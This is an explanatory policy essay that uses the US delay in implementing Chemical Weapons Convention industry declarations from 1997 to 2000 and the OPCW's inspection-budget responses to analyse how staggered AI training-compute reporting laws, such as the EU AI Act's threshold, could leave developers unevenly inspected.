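# Uneven inspection when AI compute and training-run reporting rules start at different times in different jurisdictions

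## How a late reporting law leaves others inspected

In the summer of 1999, the European Union complained that international inspectors had made most of the previous year's chemical plant visits in its member states (Kelle 1999, *Problems and Prospects of CWC Implementation After the Fourth Session*). The inspectors had not visited any commercial plants in the United States, because the US government had not finished the regulations under which American companies would report to them.

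The inspectors came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The treaty, in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons. It also opens ordinary factories to inspection, because a plant that makes pesticides or medicines may be able to switch to making chemical weapons or their ingredients.

The episode is a well-documented case of inspection asymmetry, in which authorities inspect some of those engaged in an activity but not others, because of where or when each had to report. Inspectors can usually visit only what someone has reported to them, and companies mostly report when a law requires it. A jurisdiction that passes its reporting law late therefore shields its companies from inspection during the delay. Similar conditions now exist in artificial intelligence. Governments have begun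 to require developers to report large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, but their rules differ in starting date, scope and the inspection powers they grant.

### From law to inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) places duties on states, but companies own most of the plants. Article VI, in the OPCW's text of the treaty, obliges each member to open its listed-chemical plants to inspection. Each member must also submit a declaration, a formal list of its relevant sites, within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for that member. A government needs figures that only the companies have to write this list, and it needs a law to make them hand the figures over. Article VII also requires each member to adopt the necessary national measures.

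A national law requires companies to report to a national authority, which compiles their reports into a declaration and sends it to the OPCW. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, then use the declarations to list sites and choose which of them to inspect. In the American design, companies would report to the Commerce Department and the State Department would forward the result to the OPCW in The Hague, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*.

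Under the CWC, inspectors depend on a site's declaration to know where to go and what to check. The treaty sorts controlled chemicals into three schedules, from Schedule 1, the most dangerous relative to their civilian use, down to Schedule 3. For Schedule 2, the Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, provides for inspection at "declared plant sites" that handle more than a set quantity. For the chemicals of most concern on that list, the threshold is 10 kilograms in any of the past three calendar years or in the plans for the next. According to UK government guidance (2016), the essential aim of the visit is to verify that the site's declaration is accurate.

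None of this can start without a law. Levy (1999) explained in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control* that American companies could not begin filling in their forms until the regulations were final. The rule published in the Federal Register (1999) on 30 December 1999 required companies both to report activities with the listed chemicals and to give international inspectors access. Until then the inspectors had neither the reports nor working rules for entering a commercial plant. The companies broke no reporting rule, since they had none to follow, but the government was in breach of the treaty.

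Everyone in The Hague knew that the United States had the world's largest chemical industry, but the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1999) described that industry as "currently not subject to verification". Inspectors could have found plenty of addresses in a trade directory, but this would not have given them the right to inspect.

The treaty's one way around the list is a challenge inspection, in which one member asks the OPCW to examine any facility in another member's territory. Levy notes that the other member must accept without delay. But members designed the procedure for suspected cheating, and a request amounts to an accusation, so it is poorly suited to plants that are missing from the list only because a ministry is behind with its rule-making. Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, a review of the treaty's first two years, described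 the procedure as still untested in 1999.

### Sixty visits and three countries

When a country is late in passing its reporting law, the inspectorate has to decide what to do with the visits it would have made there. In a hypothetical example, countries A, B and C have 100 chemical sites each, and the inspectorate can make 60 visits a year, each to a different site. Country C has not passed its law.

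| | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Share of all 300 sites visited | Capacity left idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three report | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20% | none |
| C is late, its visits go to A and B | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20% | none |
| C is late, its visits lapse | 20 | 20 | 0 | 13.3% | one third |

A plant in country A can expect an inspection every five years if everyone reports. If the inspectorate reassigns country C's visits, the interval falls to three years and four months, while a competitor in C gets no inspections. If the inspectorate holds those visits back, the interval in A stays at five years, but a third of the inspectors' time goes unused and 20 plants a year miss an inspection that the inspectors had time to make.

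The inspectorate therefore has to choose between equal burden and coverage. Reassigning the visits keeps coverage up but means more inspections for the early reporters, which did what they had promised. Holding the visits back protects those countries but leaves the inspectorate knowing less. Country C gets no visits either way, so the 20% in the middle row makes coverage look somewhat better than it is, because it combines 30% coverage of A and B with zero coverage of C. A government worried about C gains nothing from the extra visits.

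The size of the late country matters more than the number of late countries. Suppose visits are allocated in proportion to sites, and the late country has a share *s* of all sites. Reassigning its visits multiplies everyone else's load by 1/(1 − *s*). Holding them back leaves a share *s* of capacity idle and cuts total coverage by the same proportion. With *s* at one third, as in the example, the others' load rises by half. With *s* at one half it doubles, and with *s* at one hundredth it rises by only about 1%. This fits what happened in 1999. The Director-General counted 29 members that had sent no initial declaration, most of which had no chemical weapons or industry to declare. But the Europeans directed their complaint at one country that had declared its military sites and left out its factories.

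Reassigning inspectors also means that punctual countries receive more visits as more of the others delay. If B is late as well as C, A receives all 60 visits a year, and it would avoid them by being late too. If the inspectors are left idle instead, A receives 20 visits whatever other countries do. This is a reason to leave them idle, even though that looks wasteful, but its strength depends on whether governments time their laws with inspections in mind. In the American case, Levy blamed a bureaucratic logjam and said that industry had not resisted.

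### Where the asymmetry can arise

The illustration assumes that a common inspectorate has a single pool of visits for all member states. When one state's reporting law is late, other states can face more inspections, because someone must decide where to send the inspectors. The late state has also broken its commitment, because all the members accepted the same deadline.

Asymmetry between companies also arises when a regulator has authority only over those that sell in its market. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes its duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different kinds of task, on developers who place such a model on the European market. The Act's definition, quoted in a European Commission (2025) consultation paper, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that sells one model in the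 EU and keeps a stronger one in its own laboratory may therefore have duties under the Act only for the model on sale.

Inspection can also be uneven without any law, because some developers invite it and others don't. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, suggests that a developer could ask the cloud company that rents it chips for usage records as proof that its reported figures are right, though the company would have no legal duty to supply them. Developers who asked would be somewhat more open to checking than rivals who didn't, and they could stop at any time.

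AI has no common international inspectorate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states might one day check one another, with methods ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, but much of the technology did not exist when the paper was written. As of December 2026, AI therefore has no counterpart to the asymmetry in chemical inspection between states under one inspectorate. The asymmetry in AI is between companies, and between volunteers and everyone else.

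A late reporting law elsewhere does not increase inspections of a developer in the European market, because regulators in Brussels have no inspections set aside for laboratories in the late jurisdiction that they could shift to others. The developer's grievance is instead that its competitor has a lighter inspection load. The late jurisdiction has not broken a promise either, since governments never agreed on a common start date.

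But inspectors' time is scarce in AI too. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections that hundreds of models would pass the European reporting threshold by 2026, more than the authorities could easily assess. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models, will have to choose whom to examine. The developers it knows best are those that have notified it.

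### How developers measure a training run

In a chemical declaration the key figure is a weight. For a training run it is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nobody counts them one by one. For language models the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of words that make up the training text).

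The six is the sum of the operations in two stages of training. To process one token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which Erben and colleagues estimate takes about twice as many operations, or four. They also tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation that includes the extra work on long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P is the number in use.

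A developer can also estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. At half the peak speed, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

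Using two methods helps an inspector because they draw on different records, so a developer who wanted to understate the figure would have to falsify both sets consistently. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the comparison would miss a modest understatement.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a duty, such as reporting, applies. Lawmakers like compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it afterwards. It also rises with the cost of a run, so the duty falls on the richest companies. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than that but less than 10^26 FLOP, so a law with the higher threshold would not cover it. Two jurisdictions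 whose laws start on the same day can still produce an asymmetry if they set different thresholds.

Two reporting laws with identical compute thresholds can still lead to uneven inspection if they count computation differently. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, including samples the developer discards. Erben and colleagues would have excluded synthetic data, though they concede that a recital of the EU AI Act suggests including it.

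Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of later tuning on a version of the Llama model took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. Such tuning can considerably strengthen particular abilities while adding very little to the total compute counted toward a threshold.

### Reporting, publishing and being inspected

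A developer who reports a run tells an authority that the run exists and how large it is, but the public may hear nothing about it. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues would place the moment of learning just before training starts, when the developer has committed its chips and can predict the total compute with some confidence.

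In a published safety document, a developer tells the public how it tests its models and what it would do about a dangerous result. The document can be informative, and readers can hold the developer to it. But it is the developer's own account, and publishing it does not involve anyone else examining the model.

Inspection starts when someone other than the developer does the checking. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* distinguishes two inspection powers under the AI Act. The AI Office can demand information, with fines for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model. To do so, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission issued a regulation on these evaluations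 in 2026.

A legislature can impose any one of these duties without the others. Two developers on different continents may both be subject to an AI safety law, but one may have to file a number once a year while the other has to open its model to outside testers. Comparing only the dates the laws took effect would miss this difference.

Even strong inspection powers work best on training runs that someone has reported. Baker and colleagues treat checking declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones as separate tasks. For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, or keeping a map of the big computing clusters. They cite a figure that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so a European regulator trying to compel that information from cloud companies would need to enforce European law abroad or get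 help from other governments. Some of those governments may have late reporting laws themselves.

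## 1997 to 1999: chemical plants inspected everywhere but in the United States

In the chemical case the late government was the one with the largest industry, and it stayed late for almost three years.

Each member of the CWC must declare the civilian sites on its territory that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), which applied in the United States, set the threshold at 100 grams a year for Schedule 1 chemicals and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists thresholds of one kilogram, 100 kilograms or one tonne for Schedule 2, depending on the chemical. Members must also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because many of those plants could switch products quickly. The inspectors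 work for the OPCW and are not on loan from governments. In 1999 there were about 200, from more than 50 countries, according to John Gee, the organisation's deputy head, in Arms Control Today's *The CWC at the Two-Year Mark* (1999). They must give at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 2 site, may normally stay no more than 96 hours, and may visit at most twice in a calendar year.

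### Thirty-four months of delay

The United States signed the treaty in January 1993, and the Clinton administration sent it to the Senate that November. According to Bowman's briefing for Congress, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), supporters postponed a vote in September 1996 because they were unsure of winning it. The Senate consented by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997. The United States ratified the treaty the next day, four days before it entered into force.

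The United States then missed its deadline, which was 29 May 1997. The OPCW's text of the treaty sets a limit of 30 days after entry into force, though the Arms Control Association instead put the deadline in July 1997, three months after entry into force.

The United States could not have met that date after ratifying in late April, because it had no law authorizing it to collect the figures. A delay of a few months would have caused little trouble, but the delay grew to almost three years because four steps had to happen in sequence, and the first two, the act and the executive order, stalled.

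| Step | Date | Time since the line above | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial declaration due | 29 May 1997 | | |
| Implementing act | 21 October 1998 | 17 months | Congress tied the bill to sanctions over Iran |
| Executive order | 25 June 1999 | 8 months | Two departments disputed their roles |
| Commerce Department rule | 30 December 1999 | 6 months | Drafting, public comment and review |
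| Companies' reports due | 30 March 2000 | 3 months | Companies had to gather several years of figures |

Congress took half of the 34 months to give the government the powers it needed over private companies. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, 1998), an owner may still refuse consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant from a judge.

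The Senate passed its version of the act unanimously on 23 May 1997, six days before the declaration was due. The House then attached the text to a bill that would have imposed sanctions on foreign companies that helped Iran build missiles. The White House had warned that it would strongly oppose combining the two. The House passed the package in November 1997 and the Senate in May 1998, and Clinton vetoed it on 23 June.

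In his veto message, *Veto of H.R. 2709* (White House, 1998), Clinton objected mainly to the sanctions, which he thought would rest on too little evidence and damage cooperation with Russia. He conceded that without the chemical legislation the United States had not fully carried out its treaty obligations, and he asked Congress to pass that legislation as a separate bill. Congress instead put the same text in a huge spending bill that October.

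Hardly anyone involved opposed factory inspections as such. Smithson blames the delay on neglect and political gamesmanship between the White House and Congress. Supporters of the treaty disliked several clauses in the Senate text and had hoped to change them when negotiators from the two chambers met. But, as Bowman explains, the House passed that text unchanged, so the meeting never happened and the clauses stayed in the law.

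For the next eight months, government departments argued over which of them would write the rules, seek the warrants and deal with the treaty organization in The Hague. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation* (1999) attributes six months of the delay to a "turf battle" between the State and Commerce departments. Clinton signed an executive order on 25 June 1999, three days before the treaty's members met for their annual conference, where the missing American declaration was a main complaint. The order made the State Department the national authority under the treaty and gave the Commerce Department the power to write regulations for industry.

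After that, the process moved at an ordinary pace. The Commerce Department published a draft on 21 July and received comments from 18 respondents. One asked for a list of the registry numbers of every chemical the rule covered. The Bureau of Export Administration replied that, by conservative estimates, the rule covered at least 25,000 chemicals. The final text took effect on 30 December 1999, the day it was published.

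Companies then had until 30 March 2000 to report. Because the government was so late, they had to search old files. A company that used Schedule 2 chemicals might have to give figures for each year from 1994 to 1996, as well as annual reports for 1997 to 1999. The Department of Commerce expected only about 140 firms to report on listed chemicals. Most were large, and it thought many already kept much of the information for other purposes.

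By early May 2000 the declaration had reached The Hague. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000) reported that 84 American sites handled the more sensitive chemicals and would be open to inspection. The bureau expected 18 American sites to receive their first visit that year. According to the Arms Control Association, the Commerce Department cited a shortage of money and staff and planned to host fewer visits than the OPCW wanted, receiving only one team at a time.

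### The companies had supported the treaty

The evidence suggests that the American chemical industry did not arrange for its plants to escape inspection. Levy writes that chemical companies had helped to shape the treaty since the 1970s by forming study groups, lending experts and hosting trial inspections. Levy credits them, along with senior military commanders and Senate leaders, with winning the Senate vote, and gives the White House no credit.

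Smithson, who is otherwise scathing about American conduct, agrees. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, had repeatedly described the burdens of reporting and inspection as "reasonable and acceptable". Some companies may still not have been eager for the regulations, since an unfinished rule cost plants in the United States nothing, and supporting a treaty is easier than getting a government department to move faster. But Congress and two departments delayed the reporting law on their own, so such a law can evidently be late even when industry does not lobby for delay.

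The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its May 2000 announcement that the OPCW had already carried out more than 300 inspections of industrial sites in other countries, some of them at foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Because inspection depended on where a plant was, regardless of its owner's nationality, a corporation could have inspectors in a plant abroad while it had never filled in a form for its plants at home.

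The total of 300 is uncertain, because the department gave no breakdown and the OPCW's own figures from a year earlier were much lower. Kelle gives 155 inspections of Schedule 1, 2 and 3 sites up to the end of April 1999, and the organisation then nearly ran out of money for industrial inspections. The statement about subsidiaries does not depend on the total, though, and an American department had no obvious reason to invent it.

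### Who received the visits

OPCW inspectors worked regularly in the United States during these years, but only at military sites. The government had declared its chemical weapons stores and former weapons factories, and by 1999 the OPCW had inspectors permanently at three American plants that were destroying old stocks. In civilian industry, according to Kelle, the OPCW had made 93 inspections at Schedule 2 sites and 15 at Schedule 3 sites by late April 1999, all in other countries.

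Germany, speaking for the European Union at the conference in June 1999, said that EU members had received 64% of the Schedule 2 inspections and 54% of the Schedule 3 inspections in 1998. It blamed this on the failure of "a State Party with a major chemical industry", meaning the United States, to provide declarations.

The 54% is weaker evidence than the 64% because it represents at most eight visits, since inspectors had visited Schedule 3 sites only 15 times by the following April. The 64% is based on more visits, but it does not measure how many extra inspections the EU received because the United States was not being inspected. The EU had a great many chemical plants and would have had a large share in any case. If, for illustration, a quarter of all Schedule 2 visits had gone to the United States and everyone else's visits had shrunk in proportion, the EU's share would have been 48%.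 A European plant would then have received a quarter fewer inspections, which is a real difference, though smaller than the 64% suggests at first sight.

According to Gee, the grievance was about competition. States with large chemical industries were unhappy that their companies had to make declarations and receive many inspections while a major competitor did neither. Inspections were limited in length and frequency, so a single visit was not a crushing burden.

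The Americans had been late since 1997, but this came to a head in 1999 partly because of the order of the visits. The treaty told the Technical Secretariat to give priority, for the first three years, to initial inspections of Schedule 2 sites. By late May 1999, Gee said, inspectors had made initial visits to just over 100 of about 120 such sites. (Members had declared 315 Schedule 2 sites, but the quantity threshold for inspection is ten times the threshold for declaration, which probably accounts for most of the difference.) In the countries that had been on time, few eligible sites still awaited a first visit. Further inspections would largely be return visits to those countries' plants, while no American plant had yet been inspected.

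The OPCW had also expected the American declaration sooner, so it had scheduled industrial inspections in the United States for 1999. When these proved impossible, it moved some of them to other countries. The Arms Control Association reports that this caused resentment among the governments whose industries received the extra inspections.

Gee said that, in response, those governments had "imposed restrictions this year" on how many of their facilities the OPCW could inspect, until the United States made its declaration. The restrictions severely affected inspections. In his statement of 28 June 1999, OPCW Director-General José Bustani told the conference that the year's money for industrial inspections would already have run out if the Secretariat had not cut back. Even after the cuts, enough remained for only six more Schedule 2 and 3 inspections in 1999.

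The inspectors could have managed two or three industrial visits a week, or between 52 and 78 over the 26 weeks left in the year, so the organisation could use only about a tenth of its capacity. Bustani called this "a considerable waste" of its inspection resources. He linked the shortage of visits to the missing American declaration and to the limits that members had written into the 1999 budget. Late payment may have added to the problem. Kelle notes that by mid-April only 36 of the 121 members had paid their 1999 dues in full, leaving about 28% of the budget unpaid.

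The hypothetical inspectorate with 60 visits could either reassign them or let them lapse. The OPCW at first reassigned visits and later let them lapse.

The American delegate told the conference that the declaration was unlikely before early 2000 "at best". According to Kelle, he also criticised the "artificial limits" that other members wanted to place on industrial inspections until every initial inspection had taken place. He was right that the limits would weaken verification, but they existed because of his own government's delay. Members included a compromise on the limits in the budget for 2000.

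### Threats to stop, and other damage

Gee's interview and Bustani's statement show that other governments restricted inspections. Smithson writes in a footnote that some states on the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing committee of member states, had also threatened to stop inspections in their countries altogether until the United States declared its industry. She gives Italy, China, France and Germany as examples.

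She cites no public document for this. She says in her essay that where she gives no published source, several people with first-hand knowledge, none of them in the Technical Secretariat, confirmed the information on condition of anonymity. That is a respectable basis, and the story fits what Gee said openly, but her account is the only source for the four names and for the step from limiting inspections to ending them. If governments did make the threat in those terms, they do not seem to have carried it out by mid-1999, when Bustani told the conference that industrial inspections were proceeding "largely without incident".

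The United States is harder to blame for the 29 members, nearly a quarter of the total, that had sent no declaration at all by June 1999. Smithson argues that other countries could use the American gap as a pretext for misdeclaring military sites and declaring too few industrial ones. But that would explain inaccurate declarations better than missing ones, and a small state without a chemical industry could fail to declare without following an American example. Gee thought the practical consequences might not be very serious, though the political ones were. The OPCW treated the problem as partly a lack of expertise and sent specialists to countries that asked for help.

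The delay more clearly damaged the United States' own standing. Gee remarked that any state with incomplete declarations would probably hesitate to demand a challenge inspection elsewhere. The United States had been the first to propose such inspections, in 1984, but its lateness made it awkward to request them. Levy argues more generally that American diplomats were unconvincing when they criticized other countries' compliance while their own government was in breach of the treaty.

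Officials often played down that breach by calling it "technical". Smithson rejected the word as a euphemism for breaking a binding obligation. The word has some use, because nobody seriously thought that the United States was hiding chemical weapons in its pesticide factories. But inspectors exist so that governments don't have to rely on that kind of confidence, and they had no way to check it.

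### Exemptions for others to copy

The implementing act ended one kind of unequal treatment but introduced another, because it contained three exemptions that troubled the OPCW and the treaty's supporters.

The first, section 307 of the act, lets the President refuse a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Levy points out that only the Executive Council can halt one, by a three-quarters vote. Gee thought section 307 was contrary to the treaty on its face.

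Some officials in the Clinton administration called the clause standard wording, useful against frivolous requests, or said that no president would ever invoke it. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican whom Smithson quotes, argued that a clause the government did not intend to use would only invite other countries to follow and make cheats harder to catch.

Section 304 prohibits sending any sample that inspectors collect in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The Senate had made this a condition of ratification in April 1997, so the exemption predates the delay. Laboratory analysis can supply the strongest evidence of a secret weapons programme, and the OPCW had built up a network of approved laboratories in several countries to do this analysis. Gee noted that the treaty's term "off-site" could in principle mean another building in the same country, but that the negotiators had always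 understood it to mean a laboratory abroad.

American officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory, which could test samples without taking them out of the country. Smithson doubted this would work, because other members would have to approve the equipment and few would trust an American analysis of an American sample.

The third exemption reduced the number of plants that had to report. The treaty generally excuses mixtures that contain only a low concentration of a listed chemical, but it leaves open what counts as low. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the American act set the limit at 80%. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a solution that is half Schedule 3 chemical. It produces 500 tonnes of the chemical, far above the ordinary threshold of 30 tonnes. The plant would have to report under a 30% limit but not under the American one, which would leave inspectors without a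 declaration identifying it.

Smithson says that American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed on 30% with other governments and the Technical Secretariat. Gee said that there was no consensus, but that most members had chosen roughly 20% to 30%, and that it was hard to see how 80% could count as "low". Both agree that the American figure was far out of line. The members later adopted a common limit of 30%.

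According to Smithson, the chemical companies had not asked for these measures. Other businesses may have had more interest in parts of the act. Bowman describes another clause that exempted certain by-products and waste streams from reporting and inspection, partly to spare paper manufacturers.

The record up to 1999 is mixed on whether other countries copied the Americans. Gee knew of no other member that had put such conditions into its law, though several had hinted informally that they might. Smithson, citing a *New York Times* report of May 1998, writes that two countries had told Bustani they would adopt the same restriction on samples. Her anonymous sources also described imitation at military sites, where American officials had argued with inspectors about how many munitions the inspectors could mark and sample. Russia and South Korea later gave nearly word for word the same reasons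 for limiting such work on their own territory.

The exemptions had not yet changed the outcome of any inspection either. When Gee spoke in May 1999, no challenge inspection had taken place and the OPCW had never needed to send a sample abroad. He expected both to be rare, but valued them as deterrents because a government tempted to cheat had to consider that either could happen. He thought the American exemptions had weakened the treaty by reducing that deterrence. The exemptions also outlasted the delay. In July 2003, more than three years after American companies began to report, Bowman noted that nobody had introduced a bill to change them.

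## 1999 to 2002: holding inspections back for the late country

The conference that heard the European complaint in June 1999 also had to pass the OPCW's budget for 2000. According to Kelle, one budget dispute, over how to divide the Schedule 2 inspections among the members, was still open when the delegates arrived.

The dispute was mainly about re-inspections. The inspectors had no American plants to visit, so they would soon have little Schedule 2 work left except returning to plants they had already inspected.

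The 1999 budget had set visits aside to deal with this. The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (2000) explains that members had planned 112 industry inspections for 1999, of which 50 were for Schedule 2 plants in countries that had yet to declare them. The budget barred the Technical Secretariat from using those 50 visits at Schedule 2 plants anywhere else. The declarations did not arrive that year, and the inspectors made only the other 62 planned visits.

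### Going back to plants already inspected

Several members wanted the inspectors to visit American plants for the first time before they returned to anyone else's. The treaty's Verification Annex, which Acts Online reproduces, gave them a good argument, because its three-year priority for initial inspections still had ten months to run. Inspectors also tend to learn more from a first visit than a return visit, because they start with only the company's own report. Limiting re-inspections was also one of the few ways these governments could apply pressure, since they could not make the Commerce Department work faster.

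The United States, which objected to such limits as artificial, could also cite the annex. It provides, in the Acts Online copy, that a plant which has had its initial inspection "shall be subject to subsequent inspections". This duty applies whether or not another member has declared its industry. Giving first visits priority also does not require banning return visits. If the members had banned them, the managers of about 100 plants would have known that inspectors would not return until the United States finished its paperwork, and the American delegate could not promise a date for that.

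The Americans could add that no other country hosted so many inspectors. In 1999, by the OPCW's count, inspectors spent 74% of their working days in the United States, nearly all at plants destroying old weapons. But these were military sites, so the visits did nothing to even out inspections between American and German chemical companies. The American objection was sound as a reading of the treaty, but the US government's own breach had led to the limits.

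Director-General Bustani warned the conference against both too many and too few re-inspections. Too many would have fallen on a handful of countries whose goodwill the inspectors needed, because China, France, Germany, Italy and Japan had 71% of the inspectable Schedule 2 plants at the end of 1999. Too few would have left trained inspectors idle and known plants unwatched. Members tried and failed in 1999 to agree how often inspectors should return to a Schedule 2 plant, depending on its risk, so neither camp could show that a particular number of re-inspections was excessive.

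### A budget with two fallback rules

The compromise for 2000, which Kelle describes in detail, set inspection numbers and included instructions in case the United States was late again. It started from 50 Schedule 2 visits for countries that had not declared, which in practice meant the United States. The planners assumed that the American declaration would arrive towards the end of 1999, so inspectors could make 14 of the visits that year and leave 36 for 2000.

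Besides those 36 visits, the budget provided for 21 first visits and 10 re-inspections at Schedule 2 plants in countries that had already declared. It also covered 34 visits to Schedule 3 plants and 6 to plants making other organic chemicals, a category the treaty opened to inspection only in 2000. The total, including the 36, was 107 visits.

If the 14 visits planned for late 1999 did not take place, they would move into 2000 and raise the number of first visits from 57 to 71. The members would distribute them among all countries with declared Schedule 2 plants, taking geography into account. The Secretariat would offset the increase by cutting Schedule 3 and organic chemical visits from 40 to 26, keeping the total at 107.

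If the delay continued into 2000 and inspectors made fewer than 36 of the American visits, the unused ones would go back to Schedule 3 and organic chemical plants, but only in countries that had received no Schedule 2 inspections in 1998 or 1999. If the United States had declared nothing in 2000, the 36 unused visits would have raised the number of visits to Schedule 3 and organic chemical plants from 26 to 62. Schedule 2 plants would have received 35 first visits and 10 re-inspections, and the total would still have been 107.

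There are 10 re-inspections in each of these cases. The early reporters benefited from this fixed number because further American delay could not send more inspectors back to their plants. If the budget had instead released the 36 American visits as re-inspections, there would have been 46 for the roughly 100 plants that had already had a first visit. A plant's chance of a return visit in 2000 would have risen from about one in ten to almost one in two. The Americans also benefited, because the members did not freeze re-inspections and inspectors could make all ten before visiting any American plant.

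The rule for the 14 visits was less well designed. Countries that had declared on time had only about 20 uninspected Schedule 2 plants left. If the United States had declared no plants all year, inspectors would have had 35 first visits to make but only those 20 or so plants to visit, unless other countries declared new ones.

These figures rest on Kelle's account. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (1999) confirms that the conference adopted the budget on 2 July 1999 but does not break down the visits. Two of the figures fit other evidence. The OPCW also gives 50 as the number of visits reserved for undeclared plants, although it gives that number for the 1999 budget. The 21 first visits for countries that had declared are close to the number of plants in those countries still waiting for a first visit.

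### Sending unused visits to countries with few inspections

In September 1999, before the new budget took effect, Bustani tried something similar with what was left of the old one. He authorised 18 extra visits to Schedule 3 plants, which the clause about Schedule 2 did not forbid. He limited them to countries that had received no more than two Schedule 2 inspections since 1997. Seven of those countries had never had an industry inspection.

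With the extra visits, the year's industry inspections rose from 62 to 80. The unused part of the programme fell from 45% to 29%.

This avoided the choice between reassigning a late country's visits and letting them lapse. The inspectors kept working, and the countries that already had the heaviest load received no more visits. An early-reporting country with many plants also had nothing to gain by being late, since it would not have received the extra visits anyway. But the inspectors were checking chemicals that were less dangerous, and by visiting plants in lightly inspected countries they learned nothing about the American plants that were the reason for their spare time. The visits also took almost as much work. In 1999 a Schedule 3 inspection took about 20 inspector-days on average, compared with about 24 for a Schedule 2 inspection.

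### The first American inspections

Inspections of American plants began in May 2000. The treaty's three-year priority for initial inspections had ended on 29 April, so no American company received a visit while that priority applied.

The 14 visits planned for late 1999 had not taken place, so the adjusted numbers in the middle column below became the plan for 2000. The last column shows what the inspectors did, according to the OPCW (2001).

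| Type of visit | Original plan for 2000 | Plan after the 14 visits slipped | Carried out in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visits, Schedule 2 | 57 | 71 | 36 |
| Re-inspections, Schedule 2 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals | 40 | 26 | 75 |
| Total | 107 | 107 | 114 |

The 36 first visits in the last column were for all countries together. The budget had set aside the same number for the United States alone, which is a coincidence. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States received most of the Schedule 2 inspections that year.

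The United States could not have received 36 visits in 2000 anyway, because the Commerce Department would host only one team at a time and expected 18 first visits that year. Once the missing law was in place, the government's capacity to host teams became the next constraint. An inspectorate that saves up visits for a late country may find that the country can't receive them all when it starts reporting.

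There were also probably fewer American plants than the budget assumed. The number of inspectable Schedule 2 plants worldwide rose from 126 at the end of 1999 to 152 a year later. China, France, Germany, Italy and Japan had 90 of them at the end of 1999, and those five and the United States had 117 a year later. If the other countries' numbers hardly changed, both increases imply about 26 or 27 American plants, and the reserve of 50 visits was nearly twice as large as it needed to be. An inspectorate that holds visits back has to guess how many sites the late country has before that country has declared any, and every visit it reserves in error is one it could have made elsewhere.

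Most of the visits not used at Schedule 2 plants went to organic chemical plants. Inspectors made 48 visits to organic chemical plants, in 27 countries, although the original plan had provided for only 6. Thirteen countries received their first OPCW inspection of any kind in 2000, ten of them at an organic chemical plant. The rule for a longer delay should have produced this pattern. The treaty would have opened these plants to inspection that year even if the United States had been on time, so the rule does not explain why these visits happened at all. But the treaty did not fix their number, and the increase from the planned 6 to 48 is hard to explain without the unused Schedule 2 visits.

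### Did the gap close by the end of 2001?

After the May 2000 conference, Kelle (2000) predicted in *The CWC at Three* that the gap in inspections between countries' chemical industries would close by the end of 2001 or shortly afterwards. He also noted that countries with large industries no longer needed to limit their own inspections, which had made the 2001 budget easier to prepare.

In 2001 the inspectors turned to the United States. Nine of that year's 28 Schedule 2 inspections, or 32%, were at American plants, according to the OPCW (2002). Germany had five, China four, and France, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom two each. On the estimate above, the United States had about 17% of the inspectable plants, so it received nearly twice as many inspections as its share would suggest, as one would expect of a country that was catching up.

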